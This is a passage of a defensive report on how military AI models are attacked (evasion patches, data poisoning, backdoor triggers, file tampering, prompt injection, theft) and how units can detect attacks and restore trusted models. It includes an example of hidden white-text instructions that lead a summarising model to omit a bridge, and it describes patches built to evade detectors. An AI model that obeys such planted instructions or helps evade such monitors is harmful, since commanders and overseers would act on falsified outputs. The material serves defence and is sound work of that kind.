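# Detecting attacks on military AI systems and replacing or retraining the compromised models

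## How military AI systems are attacked

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to label objects in aerial video, to gather and sort information for commanders and, more recently, to read and draft text. Each of these systems relies on a model, the trained component that turns inputs such as images or text into outputs such as labels or recommendations. An adversary can cause wrong outputs by altering the model's weights, data, inputs or surrounding software. Some of these methods do not require breaking into the military's own network. A model is compromised when such changes mean that its users can no longer rely on its outputs.

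Public warnings about attacks on military AI are several years old. Marcus Comiter described the problem in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and Lohn (2020) described much the same problem for policymakers in *Hacking AI*, a primer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Both predate ChatGPT and contain little about language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a better guide to definitions. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

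### How a model reaches a unit

To train an image-recognition model, a developer collects thousands of pictures, and people label each one "tank", "lorry" or "ambulance". A training program runs the pictures through the model, measures how far the model's labels differ from the human ones, and adjusts the weights (the numbers that determine what the model does) to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the developer tests the model on new pictures. A model may have anywhere from a few weights to hundreds of billions, and training fits them to whatever patterns the data contain, wanted or unwanted. Nobody writes down a rule for what a tank looks like, so a reviewer can't check for tampering by reading the rules.

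Many developers skip the most expensive part of this work. They download a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller dataset of their own. Language models go through more stages. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists pre-training, fine-tuning and preference alignment (training towards the answers people prefer) as possible points of attack. Once in use, a language model may also search a store of documents and build its answer from what it finds.

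The finished model is a file that goes from a contractor to a server. It may then be copied onto a drone, because battlefield radio links rarely have the bandwidth to send all the drone's data back to a data centre. Some systems then freeze the weights, while others keep updating them with new data from the field.

An adversary can interfere at each of these steps. In January 2022, Neal Ziring, technical director of the US National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, called this long pipeline the toughest aspect of securing AI, according to an article republished by CSET. Some military practices create further openings. Labelling is slow, so forces may hand it to outside firms, and good military datasets are so expensive that different branches will want to share them. The Belfer Center pointed out that one corrupted dataset then affects every model later trained on it.

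A hypothetical drone unit illustrates how attacks differ. Its drones photograph roads and tree lines, and an onboard model labels the vehicles. Analysts check 200 labelled images a day and normally disagree with the model on ten of them, or 5%. A disagreement doesn't always mean the model is wrong, since a blurred image can mislead the analyst as easily as the model, but the unit can measure the disagreement rate every day without knowing which vehicles were actually there.

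### The attacks

In an evasion attack, the adversary alters the input and leaves the model intact. An attacker with a copy of the model's weights can calculate which small change to each pixel pushes the output furthest towards a chosen wrong label, apply those changes, and repeat while keeping the total change within a set limit. Lohn did this to a photograph of a university building that a common image model had labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. After changes that a person would struggle to notice, the model labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The code was fewer than 20 lines long and took about a second to run.

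That attack used a digital file and an exact copy of the target model, which is the easy case. A pattern painted on a vehicle has to work despite changes in distance, angle, light and camera. Researchers have achieved this with black and white stickers on road signs and, with more difficulty, against detectors that must find an object in a scene before labelling it. To evade the drone unit's model, the enemy could put a patterned panel on the roof of an armoured vehicle so that the model labels it a lorry. The enemy would not need a copy of the unit's model to design the panel. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who train a substitute model, design a pattern against it, and then use that pattern on the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories.

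Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The adversary adds or alters some of the training examples, either to make the model worse at everything or to make it fail on a few chosen targets. The crude method is to change the labels. In the subtler "clean-label" method, the attacker submits altered examples and lets the defender's own staff label them. The Belfer Center gave the example of a force training a model to recognise enemy aircraft, where the enemy poisons the training data so that the model misses certain types.

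Routine retraining is good practice against drift, but it also lets the enemy poison a model without hacking anything. If the drone unit retrains its model each month on its own footage, the enemy can drive missile launchers around under lorry-shaped covers until the labellers have marked several hundred of them as lorries. Vassilev and colleagues report a civilian parallel in industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on recent plant data to keep up with changing conditions. Researchers have shown that an attacker who feeds false sensor signals into that data can train the detector to miss a later attack.

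A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The resulting model gave that label to any later image with the patch. It still classified other images normally because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, a large network has enough capacity to memorise the poisoned examples without losing much accuracy on clean ones. Attackers can backdoor language models in the same way, and in one experiment 250 planted documents were enough to do it.

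Suppose the trigger for the drone model is an orange square on a vehicle's roof, and the hidden behaviour is to label that vehicle an "ambulance". The enemy needs access to the training process to plant this association, and later to the vehicles to paint the squares. The attack is also very hard to notice. If the square appears in one image in a thousand, analysts who check 200 random images a day will see it about once every five days. Over those five days, they will also disagree with the model about fifty times for ordinary reasons.

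File tampering targets the finished model rather than its training data. For example, an intruder could break into a contractor's update server after the acceptance tests and replace the drone unit's weights file. Training the original model properly on verified data does not prevent this. The intruder can also prepare the substitute without the original data. One published technique uses a trained network to generate a suitable trigger, then retrains the network on outside data to embed it. A supplier, or someone inside one, could also add malicious code to a component before delivery. Vassilev and colleagues classify all of these attacks as "model poisoning".

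In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a document, image or web page, and a language model follows them when it processes the material. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site on US government business, reports that researchers have used the method in experiments to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and, in a separate experiment, to take over a smart-home system. It also reports that the Pentagon now offers its staff commercial language models through a platform named GenAI.mil. In a military attack, an intelligence cell might use a language model to summarise captured files, one of which contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, to leave a certain bridge out of any summary. An officer who opened the file would see nothing odd, and the summary would omit the bridge.

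Theft leaves the model unchanged. The enemy can recover the model file from a crashed drone, steal it from a server, or record enough inputs and outputs to build an approximation. Lohn compared his triceratops exercise to designing camouflage from a recovered spy drone. That is the main military worry, because an enemy with a copy can test paint schemes in private until one works.

### Why the remedy depends on the attack

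| Attack | What the adversary has altered | Does reloading a stored copy help? | What does help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The vehicle, scene or image | No, the copy has the same weakness | Other sensors, human checks, hardening |
| Data poisoning | The training data | Only if the copy predates the bad data | A replacement trained on checked data |
| Backdoor | The training data or the weights | Only if the copy predates the planting | A clean replacement |
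| File tampering | The model file | Yes, if the copy predates the swap | A trusted copy, and closing the break-in |
| Prompt injection | A document or web page | No | Removing the material, limiting what the model may do |
| Theft | Nothing | No | A differently built model, more varied sources |

A model that has been fooled is unchanged from the one the unit tested and accepted. Withdrawing it leaves the unit without its labels and gains nothing if the same panel fools the substitute. It is easier to improve the inputs with a second pass from another angle, a thermal camera, or an analyst's look at anything near a place where armour is likely. Lohn argued for such system-level defences because a self-driving car that misreads a doctored stop sign may still brake if its radar detects crossing traffic.

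Developers can also harden the model itself. The best-established method is adversarial training, in which the developer generates evasion examples and adds them to the training data with correct labels. This takes computing time and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images. A unit should not expect too much of it, because defences against evasion have a poor research record. Vassilev and colleagues report that one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting evasion inputs, and that a later group circumvented thirteen published defences.

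Better cameras can't fix a poisoned or backdoored model, because the wrong associations are in its weights. The sound course is to replace it with a model built without the corrupted data or any model trained on that data. Fine-tuning on clean examples can partly repair a compromised model, but researchers have built backdoors specifically to survive fine-tuning of a network's last few layers. If the bad images came from a shared dataset, every other system trained on it is also suspect, including any the unit planned to use as a substitute.

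Theft of a model is hard to detect because it doesn't change the unit's own figures. Analysts still disagree with 5% of labels, and the model would pass any accuracy test the unit gave it, but the thief can now predict its mistakes. A replacement helps only if it makes different mistakes. Patterns that evade one model often evade others, so a new model from the same developer, trained on the same pictures, may not be different enough. Adding a source that works on other principles, such as radar, would probably help more than replacing the weights.

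Prompt injection does not change a language model's weights, so reloading the model does not help while the poisoned file remains in the document store. After deleting the file, the unit still has to identify which summaries drew on it.

### Attack, fault and drift

Most bad outputs are not caused by attacks. A model can be faulty from the start, as when Twitter's system for detecting misleading posts about COVID-19 flagged a remark about artificial intelligence that contained the words "oxygen" and "frequency". A model can also drift, or lose accuracy because conditions have changed. For example, analysts who usually disagree with a model ten times a day might disagree twenty times a day after snow falls, a new type of vehicle arrives at the front, or the drones get a different camera.

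Accidental failures can look identical to an attack from a model's outputs alone. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to detect a person in the road, and the Belfer Center observed that a deliberate attack would have taken the same form. Engineers cannot fully explain what a neural network has learned from its data, so they cannot tell from a wrong label alone what caused it. Intent separates an attack from an accident, and evidence of intent is generally found outside the model, in access logs, in the history of the training data, or on the roof of a captured vehicle.

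A unit needs to tell drift from an attack because the remedy for drift is to retrain on fresh data from the field, which could make the model worse if the enemy has been manipulating what the drones see. Mistaking drift for an attack also does harm, and some adversaries will try to cause false alarms. The Belfer Center listed loss of faith in a system among an attacker's possible goals, giving the example of a security camera tricked into so many false alarms that its owners switch it off. Similarly, an enemy who cannot blind the drone unit's model might try to make the unit distrust it and stop using it.

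### Why patching and backups may not be enough

Someone can deceive a model by placing the right object in front of it, without the unauthorised access that usually defines a breach. In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) gave the example of a vision system that labelled a revolver a mousetrap when only the gun's angle had changed. They recognised early that the conventional response to an intrusion, which is to find the flaw, patch it, and restore the affected machines from backup, would be poorly suited to such attacks, and they judged that incident-response staff at the time had no experience of them.

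An evasion attack exploits the way a model's weights divide one category from another, so there is no faulty line of code to patch. Lohn likened these weaknesses to hardware flaws, which are hard to fix in equipment already in use, and added that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack against it. Patches still matter for the software around the model, because intruders reach the model file through that software.

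Restoring a backup does not remove a backdoor if the model was already compromised when the backup was made. For example, poisoned images might enter a drone unit's training data in March. The contractor trains the model in April and stores a backup in May, and the enemy first uses the trigger in September. Restoring the May backup would also restore the backdoor, and retraining on the stored data may well recreate it. The unit would need a version from before March, which would not have been trained on the vehicles that reached the front over the summer. If the backdoor came in with a pretrained model from a public source, the unit's archive may contain no clean version.

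A known-good version is a stored model, together with its data and test results, that there is reason to believe no one tampered with before it was stored. A backup alone does not meet this standard, because it shows at most that a file has not changed since it was stored. If someone had already tampered with the stored model, rollback, the return to an earlier version, may restore a compromised model.

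### What has happened and what researchers have only demonstrated

There is little public evidence about attacks on fielded military models. The military cases in the Belfer Center and Lohn reports are hypothetical, and the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe are all civilian. Waltzman and Szayna's opening example could mislead readers because it adds AI to a real friendly-fire incident, as they make clear. In their version, a US tank brigade's targeting system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, so its crews shell their own side.

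Civilian cases show that people attack working models when there is something to gain. ID.me, an identity-checking service that US state agencies used for unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some by people in masks and some with deepfakes. Researchers also reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 evasion attempts. In nearly all of them, the attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating pixel changes, the method that dominates the academic literature. Attackers of military systems will probably also favor simple methods, using netting, mud and tarpaulins far more often than computed patterns.

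Outside experiments, poisoning has mostly hit models that keep learning after release. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software, someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family until the service misclassified it. None of these three attacks used a hidden trigger. Backdoors in image models, including ones triggered by physical objects such as sunglasses or earrings, have so far appeared only in published experiments.

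Among attacks on AI models, those on language models have the clearest public link to a state's interests. ExecutiveGov cites research on the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, that describes a coordinated attempt to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Follow-up work found popular chatbots citing domains linked to the network. This attack poisons the material a model learns from or consults, and it targets the general public. It is not known whether it has influenced any answers on a military platform.

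The lack of publicly reported attacks on military AI systems is weak evidence that none have happened, since armed forces have every reason to classify them. Private firms keep quiet too. According to an article that CSET republished, Lohn believed real attackers had already used these methods, based on conversations with engineers who would only hint at it. This is hearsay, though from informed people. The Belfer Center also raised the possibility that an enemy with a working attack would save it for an extremely important occasion, and the model's performance would show no sign of trouble until then.

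## Preparing for an attack

Suppose the contractor that maintains the drone unit's model reports that intruders had access to its update server for six weeks. The unit has to find out which of its models came through that server, whether the files on its drones are the ones the contractor released, what it can load instead, and which reports relied on labels from those six weeks. If someone prepared for this, the unit can answer most of these questions the same day. Otherwise, the commander will have to decide whether to keep flying while staff are still searching old emails for the answers.

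The preparations build on one another. A unit can't check a model it doesn't know it has, and a stored copy is of little use if nobody recorded what went into it.

### Inventories and component records

An inventory lists every model in use, its version, the machines that run it, and the people and systems that depend on its output. These dependencies are the hardest part to trace. A drone's model may label a vehicle, and that label may pass to a shared map and then to a decision-support system, which gathers information and recommends actions to commanders. The officer who reads the recommendation may not know that it relied on the drone's model, so someone has to warn that officer when the unit stops trusting the model.

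Large forces can't keep track of their AI systems from memory. The Pentagon is building more than 300 projects with AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Staff also adopt tools without telling anyone. In *AI Framework for CMMC*, the compliance consultancy Elevate says undocumented use is the most common AI-related finding in assessments of defence contractors, though it gives no figures.

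For each model, the unit or its contractor should also record the datasets, who labelled them, any pretrained model it was built on, the software libraries and the suppliers. The equivalent list for an ordinary program is called a software bill of materials. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) includes one in the security evidence for a model, and recommends documenting the data's origins and reliability. The data documents probably matter more here, since a list of libraries would not show that an outside firm labelled the data.

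The record of each model's components helps staff find the affected models when one component is compromised. If another unit finds poisoned images in a shared dataset, for example, staff can search the records for every model trained on it. The main allied guidance on this is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* advises organisations to track training data from one model to the next, and to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. That certificate is weak because a supplier that has never checked for compromised data can honestly say it knows of none.

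### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code. Changing one weight among millions changes about half the bits, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same code. The drone unit can therefore record the hash of the weights file it accepted in May, recalculate it before each flight, and stop if the codes differ.

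A hash alone doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the place where the unit looks it up. Someone who has broken into the update server could replace the weights file and post the new file's hash beside it. A digital signature addresses this. The contractor holds a secret number, called a private key, and gives its customers a matching public key. To sign a file, the contractor calculates the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. The unit then calculates the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to that hash. The check fails if anyone has changed the file or signed it with a different key. The contractor should keep the private key on a device that the update server can't reach, and the unit should get the public key by a route that doesn't involve that server.

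A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it, but the file may already have been compromised by then. A signature added in May to a model trained on the poisoned March images would pass every later check.

The NSA and its partners describe two ways of poisoning public data, and hashes can detect only the first. Some large image datasets are lists of web links, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace the pictures. Gaining enough control for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. If the people who compiled the list recorded a hash of each picture, anyone who downloads the dataset can detect and discard the replacements. The second attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its pages at known times. An attacker can insert false text just before a snapshot, and one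 analysis estimated that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of the site this way. Checking the snapshot against its hash wouldn't reveal the false text, because the text was already there when the hash was computed.

Signatures are much more useful when people sign the data at every step. The agencies recommend that organisations sign the original data and record every change in a log that people can add to but not delete from, and that whoever makes a change sign it. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and abandons the run if the check fails. These measures wouldn't reveal that the lorries in the March images were really missile launchers. But once an analyst discovers the deception, they can use the log to find out who added the images, when, and what else came from the same source.

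Models that keep learning in the field can't be checked against one fixed hash, because their weights change constantly. The unit can freeze such a model at intervals and sign each frozen copy, but between copies the unit has no simple way to distinguish tampering from ordinary learning.

### Models from public repositories

Hugging Face is a widely used platform for sharing pretrained models and datasets. In July 2026 the company disclosed a break-in that began when its systems processed a malicious dataset, which ran code on them. In its statement of 16 July, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the company said it had "verified clean" its published packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run). It gave a weaker assurance about the public models and datasets, saying that it had not yet found evidence of tampering and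 was still investigating.

A military developer who had downloaded a model in May and recorded its hash would not have needed to rely on that statement, since the copy was older than the break-in. A developer who downloaded one during the break-in and had no earlier hash to compare had little besides the statement to rely on. Neither developer could use a hash to find a backdoor planted by the model's uploader. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Rohit Valia, head of the firm Tumeryk, urged organisations to test open models for changes in behaviour as well as for flaws in code.

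### Stored versions and a private test set

The unit should store each known-good version of a model with its data, test results, training code, settings and signatures. It should also store the surrounding software, because a two-year-old model may not run on this year's drone computer. The Department of Defense notes that containers, which package a model with the software it needs, let teams roll back successfully. It also recommends a secure catalogue where different missions can find models and fine-tune them. An intruder may reach a catalogue that many people use, so the unit should keep at least one copy of each known-good version and its supporting files on disconnected storage that few people can open.

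How far back the saved model versions go matters more than their number. If a unit keeps only its last three monthly versions, and the enemy poisoned the data six months before anyone noticed, all three are suspect. Saving one version per quarter for two years would produce only eight files. The training data take up far more space, and the NSA and its partners accept that organisations may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant. Deleting old training data saves money, but the unit then can't retrain from a point before the attack.

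The unit also needs a set of test images that the developer has never seen, held by different people on a computer with no network connection. The allied guidance recommends keeping training and evaluation data separate so that test scores are accurate. Keeping the test images secret also protects against an attacker, because an intruder at the contractor who has them can adjust a tampered model until it passes. The contractor's engineers, if they have the images, may also tune a model to the test without meaning any harm.

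The test set also needs to be large. If a model is wrong on 5% of images, a test on 200 of them will usually give an error rate between 2% and 8%, which is too imprecise to reveal a small change. With 2,000 images, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. But if only 1% of those images show ambulances, the set has just 20 of them, so the testers should add more images of objects where a mistake would kill people. They should also store the model's answer to each image along with the overall score, because a tampered model might improve on lorries while getting worse on launchers.

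A secret test set won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger. It also becomes outdated as seasons, cameras and vehicles change, and it loses its secrecy if the testers send the contractor every image that the model got wrong.

### Logs, a fallback and contract rights

For each output, the log should record the time, the hash of the model that produced it, the input or a way to retrieve it, and any correction an analyst made. For a language model, it should also list the documents the model used, so that the unit can find every summary that drew on a poisoned file. The unit should store the log on a separate machine, so that someone who tampers with the model can't also erase the evidence. A drone with a weak radio link has to keep its log on board until it lands, so the unit will lose the log if the drone crashes.

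The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reports. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But a programme that waits until deployment to plan monitoring may find that nobody designed the system to keep logs.

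The unit should choose its fallback in advance, whether that is another model, simpler software or people, and practise with it. It should also check the component records to see whether the fallback shares any data or suppliers with the model it would replace.

Access to all this depends on the contract. If the contractor owns the weights and the agreement doesn't mention inspection, the legal work may take longer than the engineering. The contract should give the unit a copy of the weights in a form it can run, access to the training data and the contractor's server logs, and prompt notice of any break-in. It should also set a price and a deadline for emergency retraining, since the unit will have little bargaining power during an emergency.

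Suppliers of commercial language models are unlikely to hand over their weights, but a buyer can still ask for a fixed version, notice before the supplier changes it, and continued access to the previous one. Pentagon policy makes it harder to keep a fixed version. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes a memorandum of 9 January 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a requirement for "AI Model Parity", which means fielding the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A unit that follows it may change models several times a year, and each change requires a new component record and new test results.

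The US government has started to write such rights into its rules, mostly for narrow groups of users. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), Congress has told the intelligence agencies to draft template contract terms on rights to technical data and AI datasets. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 covers teams that use AI to help write software. These teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, and approved AI services must let designated authorities audit their use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction does not give a drone unit the right to inspect its own vehicle-labelling model.

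### Which systems to monitor first

Checking hashes takes almost no effort, so a unit can do it for every model. Analysts' time is scarce, so the unit should use it on the models for which a late alarm would do the most damage. That depends mainly on how much harm a wrong output causes and how easily the enemy can affect the model. A unit without a fallback is likely to go on using a suspect model after an alarm, so it has a greater need for early warning.

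The following example ranks three hypothetical systems.

| System | Harm from a wrong output | Exposure to the enemy | Fallback | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone model that labels vehicles for strikes | Crews attack the wrong vehicle or miss armour | High: the enemy controls what it sees and can recover crashed drones | Analysts label the video, but can't keep up | 1 |
| Language model that summarises captured files | A commander plans without a key fact | High: the enemy may have written the files | Linguists read the most important files | 2 |
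| Model that forecasts demand for spare parts | Lorries wait for gearboxes | Low: the enemy needs access to maintenance records or the supplier | Planners use last year's figures | 3 |

The drone model has first priority for checking because a wrong label can kill someone within minutes, and the analysts who would replace it can't label all the video. The language model is just as exposed to attack, but a commander usually has other sources and more time. If the unit has ten hours a day for checking, it might spend seven on the drone labels and three comparing summaries with the original files. It might also run the parts forecaster on its test set once a month.

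This ranking depends on how people use the models. If analysts looked at every frame and used the drone's labels only to sort the video, a wrong label would do much less harm, and the language model would rank first. If the drone unit starts to rely on the labels without looking at the video, the ranking should change that week. The Department of Defense recommends reviewing a system's security category at least every time officials reauthorise the system, but waiting until then could be much too late.

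Low exposure can also be misleading. The parts forecaster is far from the front, but if it runs on the same contractor's server as the drone model, an intruder could use it to reach the drone model. The inventory should show that the two share a server.

### What US law and guidance require

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the U.S. Congress's annual defence authorisation act, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The act became law on 18 December 2025, so the policy was due on 16 June 2026. The policy must address threats including model tampering, prompt injection, theft by extraction and attacks through suppliers. It must also cover security throughout a system's life, standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and staff training. The section also required a report to the two armed services committees by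 31 August 2026, assessing current practice, the gaps in it, and the risks from authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern.

There was no public sign of either document by October 2026. In August, three weeks before the report was due, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still owed. Section 1512 does not require the department to publish either one, so it may have met both deadlines without the public knowing.

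In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered a security framework that covers insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Procurement rules must then make contractors follow it. Contractors must protect assets including weights, training data and source code, but this duty gives the Pentagon no right to a copy. The framework must also give priority to the most capable AI systems that attackers may want most. That makes sense for preventing theft, but a unit that ranked its own systems the same way could neglect a small vehicle-recognition model that matters more in battle than a chatbot.

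Congress required a status update on the framework by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). Congress also told the Pentagon to build the framework on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which contractors show that they protect sensitive information. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, which would have extended outside assessments. Elevate reports that contractors must still assess themselves against the existing requirements, and that the AI framework remained unfinished after 16 June.

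Neither section mentions stored known-good versions or a fallback. Other parts of the act may help with prevention and testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a Pentagon team to set standards for assessing models, and NSA guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage. For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

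For now, the tailoring guide of July 2025 gives US units the most practical instructions. It covers integrity checks on software and models, secure storage, supplier standards and security language in contracts. Most of this is advice that each part of the armed forces can adapt. The guide also repeatedly refers readers to a toolkit from the Pentagon's chief AI office. That office's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Units may therefore wait some time for help applying the advice.

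The guide does not apply to systems already in operation, although the department wants organisations to use it during upgrades and annual security reviews. A model fielded before the guide may have no record of its training data, and the people who collected the images may have since left the contractor.

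## Detecting an attack on a system in use

A live monitor measures something about a working system, compares it with what the unit expects, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Some monitors check the model's file, while others check its inputs or outputs. Ordinary network security covers little of this. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at the Pentagon's chief AI office, warn in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) that penetration testers may look for familiar software weaknesses without examining how slightly altered inputs could mislead the model.

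Detection delay is the time between the start of an attack and the alarm. For the drone unit, it includes the hours before a drone lands with its recordings and the time analysts need to review them. A monitor that catches nearly every attack by the next morning is too late for a crew that acted on a wrong label at noon, so the unit also needs some checks that run on the drone.

| Monitor | Computing | Labels | Communications | On a disconnected drone? |
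|---|---|---|---|---|
| File integrity check | Under a second for a small model | None | None, if the drone stores the expected hash | Yes |
| Test for unusual inputs | Under a tenth of a second to half a minute per image | None in use | None | Only the fast ones |
| Error rate | Very little | Analysts check a sample every day | Images have to reach the analysts | After landing |
| Confidence and label counts | Almost none | None | A few numbers | Yes |
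| Known test cases | Seconds per run | Once, when preparing the set | None | Yes, but the enemy may capture the images |
| Second model | Roughly double | None | None, if both run on board | If the computer has room |
| Another sensor | Some, plus the hardware | None | None | Yes |
| Checks on documents and tool calls | An extra model run per document or action | None in use | None, if the checker runs locally | Yes, on a local computer |
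| Operator reports | None | Each report is a label | A short message | Only once someone sees the output |

### File integrity checks

Before each take-off, the drone's computer can automatically run the hash check described earlier. False alarms are rare, and most will come from a faulty update or a failing memory card, which the unit would want to know about anyway.

The check should also cover the small files stored with the weights. A model's raw output is a number, and a separate list maps that number to a word. An intruder who swaps two lines of the list can change every "armoured vehicle" label to "ambulance" without changing any weights.

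Hashing the model file at take-off doesn't detect later changes to the copy in memory, so a server that runs for weeks should reload the model and repeat the check regularly. An intruder with full control of the computer can also make it display the expected hash whatever the file contains. The check also doesn't detect evasion or a backdoor planted before acceptance.

### Tests for unusual inputs

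The simplest test compares each image with the training images on a few measurements, such as brightness, sharpness or the pattern of activity inside the model, and flags anything far outside the usual range. It will flag images of the winter's first snow as readily as an attack. It will also miss a missile launcher under a good lorry-shaped cover, because the image looks normal.

Computed patches are easier to find because they tend to cause intense activity in one small area of the model's early layers. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) describes a detector that uses this effect. The detector takes the output of the model's first layer, marks the points where activity exceeds a threshold, and groups neighbouring points into clusters. It repeats this at 20 thresholds, and a small second network then classifies the image as patched or clean based on how the clusters change.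 Earlier detectors relied on a fixed threshold, which an attacker can learn to stay under.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN on two standard sets of photographs, using patches that had succeeded in hiding an object. SpaNN classified between 86% and 95% of images correctly, compared with 57% to 70% for an older method called NAPGuard. These figures count both the patches caught and the clean images correctly passed, so a unit would still need to know the false-alarm rate.

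Even a low false-alarm rate can take up much of the analysts' time. Suppose a detector catches 90% of patches and wrongly flags 1% of clean images, and the drones take 10,000 images a day, ten of which show a patched vehicle. The analysts would get about 109 alerts a day, and only nine would be real. Checking them all would use more than half of the 200 checks the analysts can do a day.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of patch defences. It tested 11 defences on images of people with 94 types of patch, and scored each by average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. Against patches meant to hide people, undefended detectors averaged about 31 out of 100. The best defence, NutNet, raised this to about 77 and took roughly 70 milliseconds per image. PAD did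 almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

Natural-looking patches were the hardest to remove, but they did less damage to undefended detectors. These detectors scored over 70 against two natural-looking types and between 34 and 44 against three that were more garish.

Scores depend heavily on which patches the defence was trained on. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), classifiers were between 86% and 100% accurate on patches from their training data. Zheng and colleagues tested a defence called SAC on a type of patch that was not in its training data, and it scored 4. After they retrained it on their larger collection, which still didn't include that type, it scored 71. A unit that uses a patch detector should therefore train it on as many kinds of patch as it can find, including any its own troops photograph at the front.

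Attackers who know the defence do much better. Zheng and colleagues designed attacks with full knowledge of each defence and defeated many of the defences, including SAC. PAD held up well, partly because it uses a large and complicated model that makes attacks hard to compute, but the model also makes PAD slow. NutNet was less robust, so a drone unit that chose it for its speed would be taking a risk.

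Byrd Victorica and colleagues attacked their detector, SpaNN, by training patches both to hide an object and to lower SpaNN's score. Patches trained with more weight on evading SpaNN hid fewer objects, and their ability to hide objects fell faster than SpaNN's ability to detect them. This is encouraging, but the developers were testing their own detector, and they used single patches on one set of photographs of people.

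There is little evidence about how any of this would work from the air. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches with a phone from 3, 6 and 9 metres, and found that the patches became less effective with distance. PAD, which performed very well on digital images, sometimes wrongly identified the people in these photographs as patches. A drone photographs vehicles from above and from much farther away, so the unit would have to repeat the tests with its own cameras.

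### Error rates and confidence

Models usually attach a confidence score to each label. A drone can keep a running average of these scores, and a count of each label, in a few bytes. Confidence often falls when conditions change, but it is poor evidence about attacks, since Lohn's doctored photograph made the model more confident. The label counts are probably more useful. If the share of vehicles on a road labeled "ambulance" triples in a week, someone should check the images.

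Measuring errors directly takes people. The number of disagreements in the analysts' 200 daily images varies by chance around the usual ten, so the unit needs a rule for when to worry. Suppose it raises an alarm at 17 or more disagreements. If each image has the same chance *p* of a disagreement, independently of the others, the chance of an alarm on a given day is:

P(alarm) = the sum, for *k* from 17 to 200, of C(200, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*)

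Here C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 200. At the normal rate of 5%, the sum is about 0.024, so the unit gets a false alarm on about 2.4% of days, or about once every six weeks. If an attack doubles the rate to 10%, the sum is about 0.79, so the unit would have about a 79% chance of catching the attack on the first day and about a 4% chance of missing it on both of the first two days.

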